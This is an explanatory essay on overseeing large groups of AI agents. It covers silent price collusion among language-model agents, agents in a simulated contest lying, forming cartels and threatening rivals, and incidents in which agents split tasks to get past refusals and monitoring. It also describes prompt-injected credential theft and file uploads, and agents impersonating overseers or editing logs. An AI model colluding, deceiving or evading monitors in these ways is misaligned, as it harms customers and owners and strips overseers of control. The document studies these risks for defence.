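One objection is that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so that their designers had not foreseen. They would not need the same goals, because they could divide the gains. In an extreme version, nearly isolated systems would infer one another's existence and reason their way to the same plan. Drexler replied in 2019 that systems this perceptive would also infer the existence of judges and competitors unlike themselves, and would see that deception was risky. That reply depends on the judges being different,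 and if all the firm's agents are copies of one model, they would correctly infer that the judge is a copy too.

### How sellers can collude in silence

Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Suppose two analysis agents bid for each forecasting job, and the director picks the lower bid. The highest price the director will accept yields a profit of 100 credits per job. If both agents always bid that price and share the work equally, each earns an average of 50 per job. An agent that bids slightly less gets every job and earns almost 100 on each, until the other notices and starts bidding at cost, which leaves no profit for either. To keep prices high, each agent only has to see the other's bids and expect it to retaliate against undercutting.

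The textbook calculation compares the two choices. Let *n* sellers share a total profit of *π* per round, and let *d* be the weight that each seller gives to the next round compared with this one. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

(*π*/*n*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *π*/[*n*(1 − *d*)].

A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for *k* rounds before they notice, and nothing afterwards:

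*π*(1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*k*−1)) = *π*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*).

Keeping to the high price is at least as good when 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *d*^*k*, which means

*d*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives this condition for any number of sellers when detection is immediate, and for two sellers when detection is delayed. The table shows the smallest *d* that can sustain collusion.

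| Sellers | Noticed after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Hiding behavior therefore makes collusion harder even where no gateway blocks a message. The firm could keep bids sealed and publish the winning prices weeks later. It could also hold fewer, larger auctions. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion, because bidders then had more to gain from undercutting and had to wait longer to retaliate. If the two analysis agents give each day 0.95 times the weight of the day before, they can sustain collusion in daily auctions. With one auction every 30 days, the weight on the next auction falls to 0.95^30, or 0.21, well below the 0.5 needed to sustain collusion.

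For an AI agent, *d* depends largely on its instructions and on how long it runs. It is 0 for an agent that does one job and then stops, with no goals for what happens afterwards, and close to 1 from one day to the next for an agent that has to earn as many credits as possible over a year.

The effect of a delay depends on how long it lasts, not on how many rounds it covers. Twenty rounds of bidding may take agents less than a minute, so hiding prices for twenty rounds would hardly matter to an agent that plans for the whole year. In an MIT lecture, the economist Glenn Ellison points out that the formula implies thousands of firms could collude if they noticed price cuts within a day, which clearly does not happen. He thinks imperfect monitoring is probably the most important reason collusion is harder in practice.

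A seller that loses an order often can't tell whether a rival undercut it or the customer bought nothing. If sellers always forgave a bad round, cheating would be profitable, so they have to start a price war for a few rounds whenever sales vanish, even when nobody has cheated. With two sellers, Ivaldi and colleagues find that this arrangement works only if *d* is at least 1/[2(1 − *μ*)], where *μ* is the chance that no customer buys in a round. If that chance is 20%, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and if it exceeds 50%, the arrangement fails however patient the sellers are.

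Agents that meet the threshold may still compete, because competing remains a stable outcome too. To collude, they also have to settle on a price, and messages make that easier. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) shows that sellers who coordinate only by following one another's price increases end up charging less than the best price they could have sustained. Blocking messages may therefore reduce the harm even when it doesn't prevent collusion.

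### From simple programs to language models

Economists first studied this kind of collusion in much simpler software. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices repeatedly and learn by trial and error from their own profits. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that the programs learned to compete if they could not see each other's prices or gave too little weight to the future, which is consistent with the formula.

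These programs needed about a million rounds to learn to collude, or 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned much faster. There is also some evidence from real markets. Petrol margins in Germany rose after stations adopted pricing software, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose only once both had adopted it.

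Language models already have some knowledge of markets from their training data. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms that kept memories were able to divide several product markets among themselves without communicating directly.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of the conditions on Drexler's lists. They had copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs of each version. The agents sent no messages, but most could see their rivals' past prices. They instructed "patient" agents to give the next round a weight of 0.95.

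| Sellers | Price above the two-seller competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see the other's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one that values only the current round | 10% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| A language model and a simple learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

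Hiding prices from just one agent removed about two-thirds of the increase. Mixing models of different sizes did almost nothing, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Diversity helped only when the agents worked in very different ways or had different aims.

Keppo and colleagues understate collusion among three or more sellers because they compare all the prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. Under the study's own demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels. Prices among the five sellers had not settled by the last round, so some of their 15% may not be due to collusion. Adding sellers still seems to reduce collusion, but by less than the original figures suggest.

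Tuning agents for profit could undo some of this. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents colluded more stably when an automated process had refined their instructions to increase profit, and the effect carried over to new markets.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

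The first result is clear collusion. The second is harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete fully. Anthropic calls the second result collusion but does not say how far above cost the matched prices were.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a similar game without mentioning collusion in the instructions. Three sellers with a cost of 10 per unit set prices for ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over the run or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the sellers were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient, reward-seeking persona as well. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance. The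 sellers could also broadcast messages to one another, so the experiment does not show that they would have colluded without communicating.

In another of their experiments, agents colluded by exchanging favors. Three agents each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only twenty hours were available at the low price. An agent that had finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue and itself to the back. When these moves were free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and the second could not afford to finish its job. A fee of $80 per use made the alliance temporary. Limits on what agents may read would not have prevented this exchange, because a place in the queue is a form of value. The fee resembled the small taxes that Tomašev and colleagues propose for dealings between agents.

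### Testing whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices can have a more innocent cause. An agent may charge too much because it misunderstands the market, and would do so whatever its rivals did. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test to tell the difference:

1. Copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, force one agent to cut its price by 10% for one round.
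3. Let both markets continue and compare how the other agent behaves.
4. Check whether it cuts its own price by more than a seller interested only in current profit would, and whether the first agent loses money by its cut.

Of nine language-model pricing agents with no special training for the game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior, since some other models also wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

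Tran and Yu also trained a small model against different rivals. The model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its own price high and never responded to a cut. The model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In the runs they compare most closely, both pairs charged almost the same price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the pair that had learned to match cuts made a 10% cut unprofitable. It did so in four of nine training runs. Nobody had trained this model to enforce a cartel, but it did so when paired with its own copy, as could happen if two competing firms used the same model.

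Customers overpay whether agents enforce a high price or charge it out of habit, but the owner's remedy differs. If agents enforce the price, hiding bids or bringing in a very different agent may break up the arrangement. If an agent overcharges out of habit, hiding bids will achieve nothing, and the owner has to cap its price or retrain it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that simple learning programs can get stuck at high prices indefinitely without communication or shared data, and warns that tests for punishment can miss this.

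### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model can also act together because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents could use this tendency to agree on a price or a code word by each picking the first one that came to mind. This would not require any message to pass through a gateway, and neither would a plan made before separation.

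Being similar doesn't always help agents, just as correlated errors don't help checkers. In a repeated game where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

Discussion can make agents conform even more. Huang and colleagues found that a moderator that initially opposed the majority could give in over repeated rounds. When one agent was labeled an authority, others abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted its view. Compartments help here if agents must record their own answers before they see anyone else's.

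### Lessons from the July 2026 incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated still acted together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws four lessons from this attack and two other incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published the lessons.

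A group can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had its model Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. Splitting the work this way got past both the copies' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Anderson observes that developers' published safety reports contain hardly any tests of groups. Compartmentalization makes a harmful project harder for agents to recognize, because each agent sees only its own small task. Someone must therefore review the whole project before the firm divides it up.

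Anderson also warns that many copies of a model can go wrong at once. Bad ideas may spread from agent to agent, or the copies may all react badly to something they share, such as a code repository or a popular website. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not rule this out. Anderson therefore wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. For the same reason, compartments that all read the same files are less separate than they look.

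The third lesson is more speculative. Anderson expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. Shutting down the groups that people detect may also leave behind the most persistent and secretive ones. The July incident gives only mixed support for this, since the group kept to the modest aim of getting answers to its evaluation.

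Training that prevents one problem can cause another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. But after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. A later model, which Anthropic trained without that material and some business training, did not show these behaviors.

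Anderson expects that penalizing agents whenever a monitor catches them colluding would teach them to collude more subtly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that training against open discussion, the easiest form of collusion to detect, could push agents towards silent coordination or signals hidden in their choice of words or the timing of their bids.

The firm could use tests like Tran and Yu's without training its agents on them. The director could copy the bidding system, make one analysis agent underbid, and see whether the other retaliates. The accountant could plant a bad forecast and see whether the checker approves it. If it does, the director should replace the checker or change what it earns credits for, and keep the planted forecast out of its successor's training data.

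## Monitoring the collective and keeping people in charge

Planting a bad forecast tests one checker, but a large collective does far more than its owner can inspect by hand. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 30 actions an hour, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, for a total of 30,000. At a minute per action, reviewing them all would keep 500 people busy around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of the week with staff who work 40 hours each would take 500 × 168/40, or 2,100 reviewers, more than two for every agent.

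An automated monitor can read every action, but people still have to review its false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of about 30,000 harmless actions an hour, they receive about 30 false alerts an hour. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would occupy five people.

Real monitors can be less accurate. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, grants permission in the user's place. According to the news site Forkast, the classifier blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the 1,000 agents would set off about 120 false alerts an hour. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 2.5 of the 3 harmful actions each hour and miss one every two hours. Only about one alert in fifty would be real, so a reviewer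 used to dismissing false alerts may well dismiss a real one too.

### What sampling, escalation and approval miss

The owner can reduce the amount of reading by having people check a random sample of actions. Reading 1% of the 30,000 actions takes five people. If agents repeat the same misconduct 300 times, the sample will include at least one case with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A single harmful action has only a 1% chance of being included, so sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, though it works well for repeated misconduct. Either way, reviewers see the action only after the harm has happened.

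Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It changed this practice after its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 141,000 past transcripts for such cases and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

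Anthropic then used escalation, passing suspicious cases from a quick check to a more careful one. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the only serious incidents it found were the same four. At a minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million. But escalation only catches what the first check flags, so Claude would not have reviewed a break-in that left none of the expected signs.

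People can also overrule a correct alarm. Anthropic reports that its monitors flagged flawed training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks then stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was also producing new environments faster than it could vet them. For high-risk evaluations, it has since built a classifier that responds without waiting for human review. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. This keeps a slow review from letting the action through, but a false alarm also ends the task of an agent that did nothing wrong.

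Approval requires a person to agree before an agent acts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, but the company also found that people paid less attention as they saw more requests. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox cut the requests by 84%. The same cut would still leave 4,800 of the 30,000 actions an hour needing approval, enough work for 80 reviewers. The owner of a large collective would have to require approval only for a short list of actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Agents could then do harm through many small steps that are not on the list.

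Experienced users of Claude Code approve more requests automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off track. Anthropic expects this style of oversight to work much less well with many agents, because a person has to notice a problem before they can interrupt.

An attacker can also reach an AI system through the person who instructs it. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, it asked Claude to read the employee's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a monitor that compared Claude's actions with the user's instructions had no mismatch to flag. Only limits on what Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

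McCann argues that monitors of this kind will always make some mistakes. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. He proposes instead that agents act only by submitting requests in a fixed format, such as "pay €200 to vendor 17", to a single boundary that checks each request before carrying it out. The boundary can always check whether an agent has permission to pay vendor 17, but people or fallible monitors still have to judge whether the vendor has earned the money.

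### A thousand agents behind one gateway

Anthropic combined a single boundary with two kinds of monitoring in an experiment that Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes. A team of 1,000 agents had to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. One agent led and 999 helped. The work went as follows:

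1. The lead split the problem into parts and assigned them to helpers.
2. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, on its own virtual machine, with no internet access.
3. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
4. One gateway carried all traffic out of the sandboxes, to the Claude model, a shared database and a shared code repository. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.
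5. When an agent submitted a proof to the repository, an automatic grader checked it.
6. A separate monitor later reviewed every action the team had taken.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version took dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a platform built for such work. The new team started with 47 results from that version and a list of 59 milestones, so the comparison does not show how much the extra agents helped.

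Nobody directed the agents during the run, although the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. People had set the limits beforehand and left the live checking to machines. They could hardly have done the checking themselves, because at 30 actions an hour per agent, the run would have produced 861,000 actions, which would take one person over seven years to read.

Martin concludes that such teams can pursue ambitious goals "within carefully designed safety boundaries". The agents finished the proof, so the boundaries did leave them able to work. The proof doesn't show how much misconduct the classifier and the monitor would catch, but the owner can test this by planting some. The task was also unusually easy to verify, because a program can check a proof but not the firm's forecasts.

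Although the agents ran in 1,000 separate sandboxes, they formed a single information compartment because they could all read from and write to the same database. A misleading note could have reached all of them. The benefit was that their messages passed through a gateway the owner controlled, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had used a message board nobody had approved.

### When every part passes its check

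A classifier that judges one command at a time can miss harm that many agents cause together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a paper from the Spanish bank Santander, simulates such a failure in lending (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026).

They modeled 200 credit-scoring agents and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had thin files, meaning few past credit records, so the agents' estimates for it were less certain. Each agent subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

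score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty,

where *λ* is the agent's caution. If *λ* is 0.3, an applicant with an estimate of 0.50 scores 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.41 with a full file, but 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.305 with a thin one. With a cut-off of 0.35, the agent would accept the first applicant and reject the second.

The check on each agent tested only whether applicants with the same final score got the same decision, and every agent passed every time. But the agents also became more cautious in response to shared news of loan losses, and the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points, which was the limit, to 41. In a second version, a monitor measured the gap. Whenever it exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

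The agents were formulas, not language models, and the monitor was given the exact gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore present the result as an illustration and make no claim about real lending. It also illustrates something slightly different from their title. The check they used measured the wrong thing. Each simulated agent favored full files on its own, so a check on each agent's approval rates could have exposed the problem.

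One reason to monitor the whole population of agents is that the collective can exceed a limit that each agent meets. Suppose an application must pass four agents in turn, and each agent's pass rates for two groups of applicants may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If each agent passes 95% of the applicants who reach it from one group and 91% from the other, all four comply. But 81.5% of the first group (0.95^4) and 68.6% of the second (0.91^4) pass all four agents, a gap of 12.9 points.

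Small samples can hide a gap too. If an agent has decided 50 applications from each group and approves about half, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates is roughly 20 points, so nobody could tell a 5-point gap from chance. If 200 such agents pool their records, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points.

### Statistics for a whole population

To detect changes that no specific rule covers, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose comparing what the population does with what its owner expects:

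*M*₂ = 1 − *D*/log 2.

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. *M*₂ is 1 when the agents' decisions match the expected proportions exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap at all.

Suppose the imaginary firm expects its analysis agents to rate 10% of companies "sell". If they begin to rate 30% "sell", *M*₂ falls only to about 0.95. The firm would therefore have to set the alarm's threshold close to 1, and it would need records of ordinary days to know how close. The alarm would also go off in a real recession, when more companies deserve a "sell" rating.

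In a simulation with eight types of action, one of them prohibited, *M*₂ typically gave warning 65 steps before the agents broke the rule, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. *M*₂ gave this early warning because the simulated agents always changed their mix of harmless actions for 70 steps before the prohibited ones increased. Agents that went straight to the prohibited action would not produce that signal. *M*₂ also misses any harm that leaves the proportions of actions unchanged. If a lender keeps approving 60% of applicants but gradually shifts approvals from people with little credit history to people with extensive histories, *M*₂ stays at 1 unless it counts the groups separately.

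Population-level monitoring also requires every important action to pass through a point where the owner can block it. The owner must be able to express each rule for the collective as a statistic with a limit, which is possible for approval rates but not for treating customers with dignity. The figures must arrive in time to prevent serious harm. The firm would know by evening how many companies its agents had rated "sell", but might wait a year to learn how often those ratings were right.

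When a statistic crosses its limit, the system would lower the agents' authority. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Produce outputs that have no effect until reviewed | Review every one |
| 1 | Propose actions and give its reasons | Approve them within a set time |
| 2 | Act within tight limits | Respond when it reaches a limit |
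| 3 | Act within broad limits | Audit it periodically |
| 4 | Act freely in well-understood, low-risk areas | Look at exceptions afterwards |

Only people could raise an agent's level, but a violation could lower it immediately. Reviewers' attention also limits how many agents can keep working after being lowered. If an alarm moved 1,000 agents from level 2 to level 0, reviewers would face up to 30,000 outputs an hour. In practice, most of the agents would stop, so the owner should plan for a shutdown and decide in advance which work people will keep going.

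### The overseer as a target

To measure the gap in approval rates, the lender's monitor needs data on which applicants have thin files and what every agent decided about them, which gives it access to information from every compartment.

In the earlier example, twelve agents are split into four compartments of three, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any given agent. If the firm adds an overseer who can read all twelve stores of data and runs the same 2% risk, the expected number of exposed stores rises only from 0.7 to 0.9. But the chance of all twelve being exposed at once rises from about 1 in 84,000 to about 1 in 50. An overseer who can also give orders to every agent is an even more valuable target.

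In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analyze human oversight as if it were software that an attacker wants to break into. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They start from four things overseers need to be effective and find ways to attack each.

| What overseers need | How an attacker could take it away |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the AI is doing | Alter the logs, or disable the software that helps people interpret them |
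| Power to intervene | Flood the overseers' network, or give the AI enough access to override them |
| Control over their own actions | Threaten them, or steal their login and act in their name |
| The right motives | Bribe them, or get an accomplice hired |

The attacker may be the AI itself. Ditz and colleagues describe an agent that uses its tools to find an overseer's login credentials and then impersonates the overseer, bypassing human oversight completely. Defenses include preventing agents from accessing those credentials or editing logs.

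The overseer's tools can also carry an attack from one compartment to another. After the test with the stolen credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the malicious prompt in an internal chat to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An AI monitor is constantly exposed to this risk because it has to read whatever the agents write, including text an attacker has planted.

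Isolating an agent should not shut out its overseers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that hides the rest of the user's computer from the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that the virtual machine also hides the agent from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring. Logs may also fail to reveal that an agent has leaked data, because a transfer through an approved channel appears as a successful, authorized request.

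### Dividing the overseers

The owner can instead give each compartment its own monitor and send only summaries to the center. A local monitor may also have information that a central one can't get. For example, Claude Cowork's gateway originally allowed all traffic to Anthropic's servers, because the product needs them. An outside party showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to those servers using the attacker's account key. The gateway allowed the upload because its destination was approved, and the servers accepted it because it looked like it came from an ordinary customer. Anthropic fixed this by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that rejects any key except the session's own.

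But local monitors can miss harm that agents divide among compartments. Suppose each of the firm's four monitors sounds an alarm when its team sends more than 100 client records to one outside address in a day. If each team sends 80 to the same address, the address receives 320 records and no alarm sounds. A central overseer who saw only the daily total for each address would notice this without reading any records. If the teams used four different addresses, the totals would not help, and someone would have to compare the contents of the records.

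For such cases, the firm could let an overseer open records from several compartments for one investigation, provided a second person consents and the access expires on a set date. This keeps the overseer's everyday access small, but it works only if the summaries give someone a reason to investigate. Using the same model for every monitor would leave another gap, because copies tend to miss the same errors.

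The firm can also separate the power to read data from the power to act. Someone who can only stop agents can cause a costly delay but can't steal data. The number of people needed to approve a stop should depend on whether a wrongful stop would be worse than being unable to stop the agents. Suppose the firm's three people each have a 2% chance of having their login stolen and are each out of reach 20% of the time, all independently.

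| To stop the agents takes | Chance that an attacker can stop them | Chance that the firm can't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Any two people | 0.1% | 10.4% |

One person should be enough to stop the agents, because a needless stop usually does less damage than a failure to stop. Restarting them or widening their access should take two people, because those actions are less urgent and more useful to an attacker.

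Banks already divide oversight among three lines of defense, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues apply the same division to agents. The business unit that runs the agents answers for what they do. Risk and compliance staff set the limits and question the measurements. Internal auditors, who have no operating role, examine whether the controls work. The researchers warn that an institution could set all this up on paper without actually supervising the agents.

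Regulators increasingly require human oversight, but a reviewer who never does the work gradually loses the ability to judge it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe a credit analyst who has not exercised judgment for years and so can't meaningfully review a credit agent. They propose measuring reviewers' skill before automation begins, testing it regularly on realistic cases, and requiring a minimum amount of practice. In the firm, the accountant could prepare one forecast a month without the agents. The director could also mix known errors into the real alerts and count how many the accountant catches. If the count falls as the number of alerts rises, the firm is running more agents than its people can supervise.

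## What division does to performance

Gateways make the imaginary firm easier for three people to supervise, but they may also make its forecasts worse. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of what human institutions can teach people about controlling AI, raises the general question of whether controlling a group requires limiting how well it thinks, or whether some controls keep working as the group becomes more intelligent.

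The survey lists studies in which human groups mostly outperformed individuals. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, partly, it seems, because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. In a 1952 study, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at twenty questions, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. The members of these groups could all talk to each other, so the studies provide little evidence about how restricting communication between them would affect performance.

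Experiments with AI agents come closer, but most compare a team with a single agent. Their results therefore combine the effect of splitting the work with the effect of restricting what the agents tell each other.

### Watches, safes and nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, they have to put down their work, and anything unfinished falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so a call can undo his work on hundreds of parts. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of those units into a watch, so a call undoes his work on fewer than ten parts.

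If *p* is the chance of a call while a watchmaker adds any one part, the average number of additions it takes to put together *n* parts without a break is

[(1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1]/*p*.

Tempus has to manage this once, with *n* = 1,000. Hora has to manage it 111 times with *n* = 10, once for each of the 100 small groups, the 10 larger units and the watch itself.

| Chance of a call per part | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora |
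|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2.3 million | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |

At one call per 100 parts, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000, because he counted only five parts of work for each group Hora started, although a finished group takes ten. With no calls, Hora is 11% slower because he also has to join the groups together. The two are equally fast at roughly one call per 5,000 parts. For a team of agents, a call corresponds to a mistake that ruins all the unfinished work. Division therefore saves time when such mistakes are common, but starts to slow the team down as agents become more reliable.

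Hora's method works because the parts within a group depend heavily on one another and only slightly on other groups. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* calls such a system "nearly decomposable", meaning its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. It also helps if people can tell that one part is right before they finish the others. A burglar facing a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If a defect in the lock reveals when each dial is correct, the average falls to about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total.

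Some of the firm's work divides this cleanly. A table of figures from one filing stays correct whatever happens to the next filing, and an agent can check it against its source. The client's report doesn't divide as cleanly, because a change in one forecast may alter the headline, the warnings and the advice. Three agents that each wrote a third of the report would keep undoing one another's work.

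In *Organization Design*, Galbraith (1974) built on Simon's work to explain why organizations take different forms. The less people know about a task in advance, the more information they have to exchange while they do it. An organization can reduce that need by giving each unit everything its job requires, or by accepting slower work. Otherwise it needs better reporting to the center or more direct contact between units. Gateways restrict direct contact, so they suit routine work better than unpredictable work.

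How the parts depend on one another matters too. Agents that read separate filings only have to hand in their results, and analysis can start once it has extraction's tables. But an analyst and a client who revise a forecast together go back and forth many times, and each exchange would have to pass through a gateway, so no single structure is likely to suit the whole firm.

### Several agents on one budget

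The largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), covers 260 combinations of team structure, model and test, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, which left each team member less for its own thinking.

In the independent teams, agents worked without communicating and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralized teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results, and the others talked only to it. In the decentralized teams, agents debated as equals. A hybrid design combined a coordinator with some debate. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

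| Test | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The financial test resembles the firm's work. One agent read regulatory news, another searched company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to investigate these subjects one at a time and ran out of capacity to examine them in depth.

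In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The task was too short to be worth dividing, and the team used its budget on messages about it.

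Communication between agents adds turns even where it helps. A single agent took 7 turns on average, the independent team 11, the decentralized team 26, the centralized team 28, and the hybrid team 44.

The independent teams did poorly partly because the experiment merely joined their answers together. An owner who isolates several agents can instead take a vote or pick the best answer, which would probably work better. Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for centralized ones, but those figures measure extra work in the agents' records. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

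The researchers suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That fits the watchmakers, and the rule held in 15 of 16 cases on two tests they added later. But the statistical term that tests the rule is no longer reliable once the analysis accounts for having only six tests. The results also include a counterexample, in which a single agent completed 35% of the financial tasks and 34% of the tasks in the sixth test, which involved typing commands into a computer. With a coordinator, the success rate rose to 63% on the financial tasks and fell to 28% on the sixth test. How the task divides evidently matters at least as much as how hard it is.

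### Why isolation and free discussion both fall short

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tried three ways of organizing OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level mathematics problems, the hardest in a set called ArXivMath. Independent agents solved 35% (about 8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and an organization that worked in phases solved 78% (about 18).

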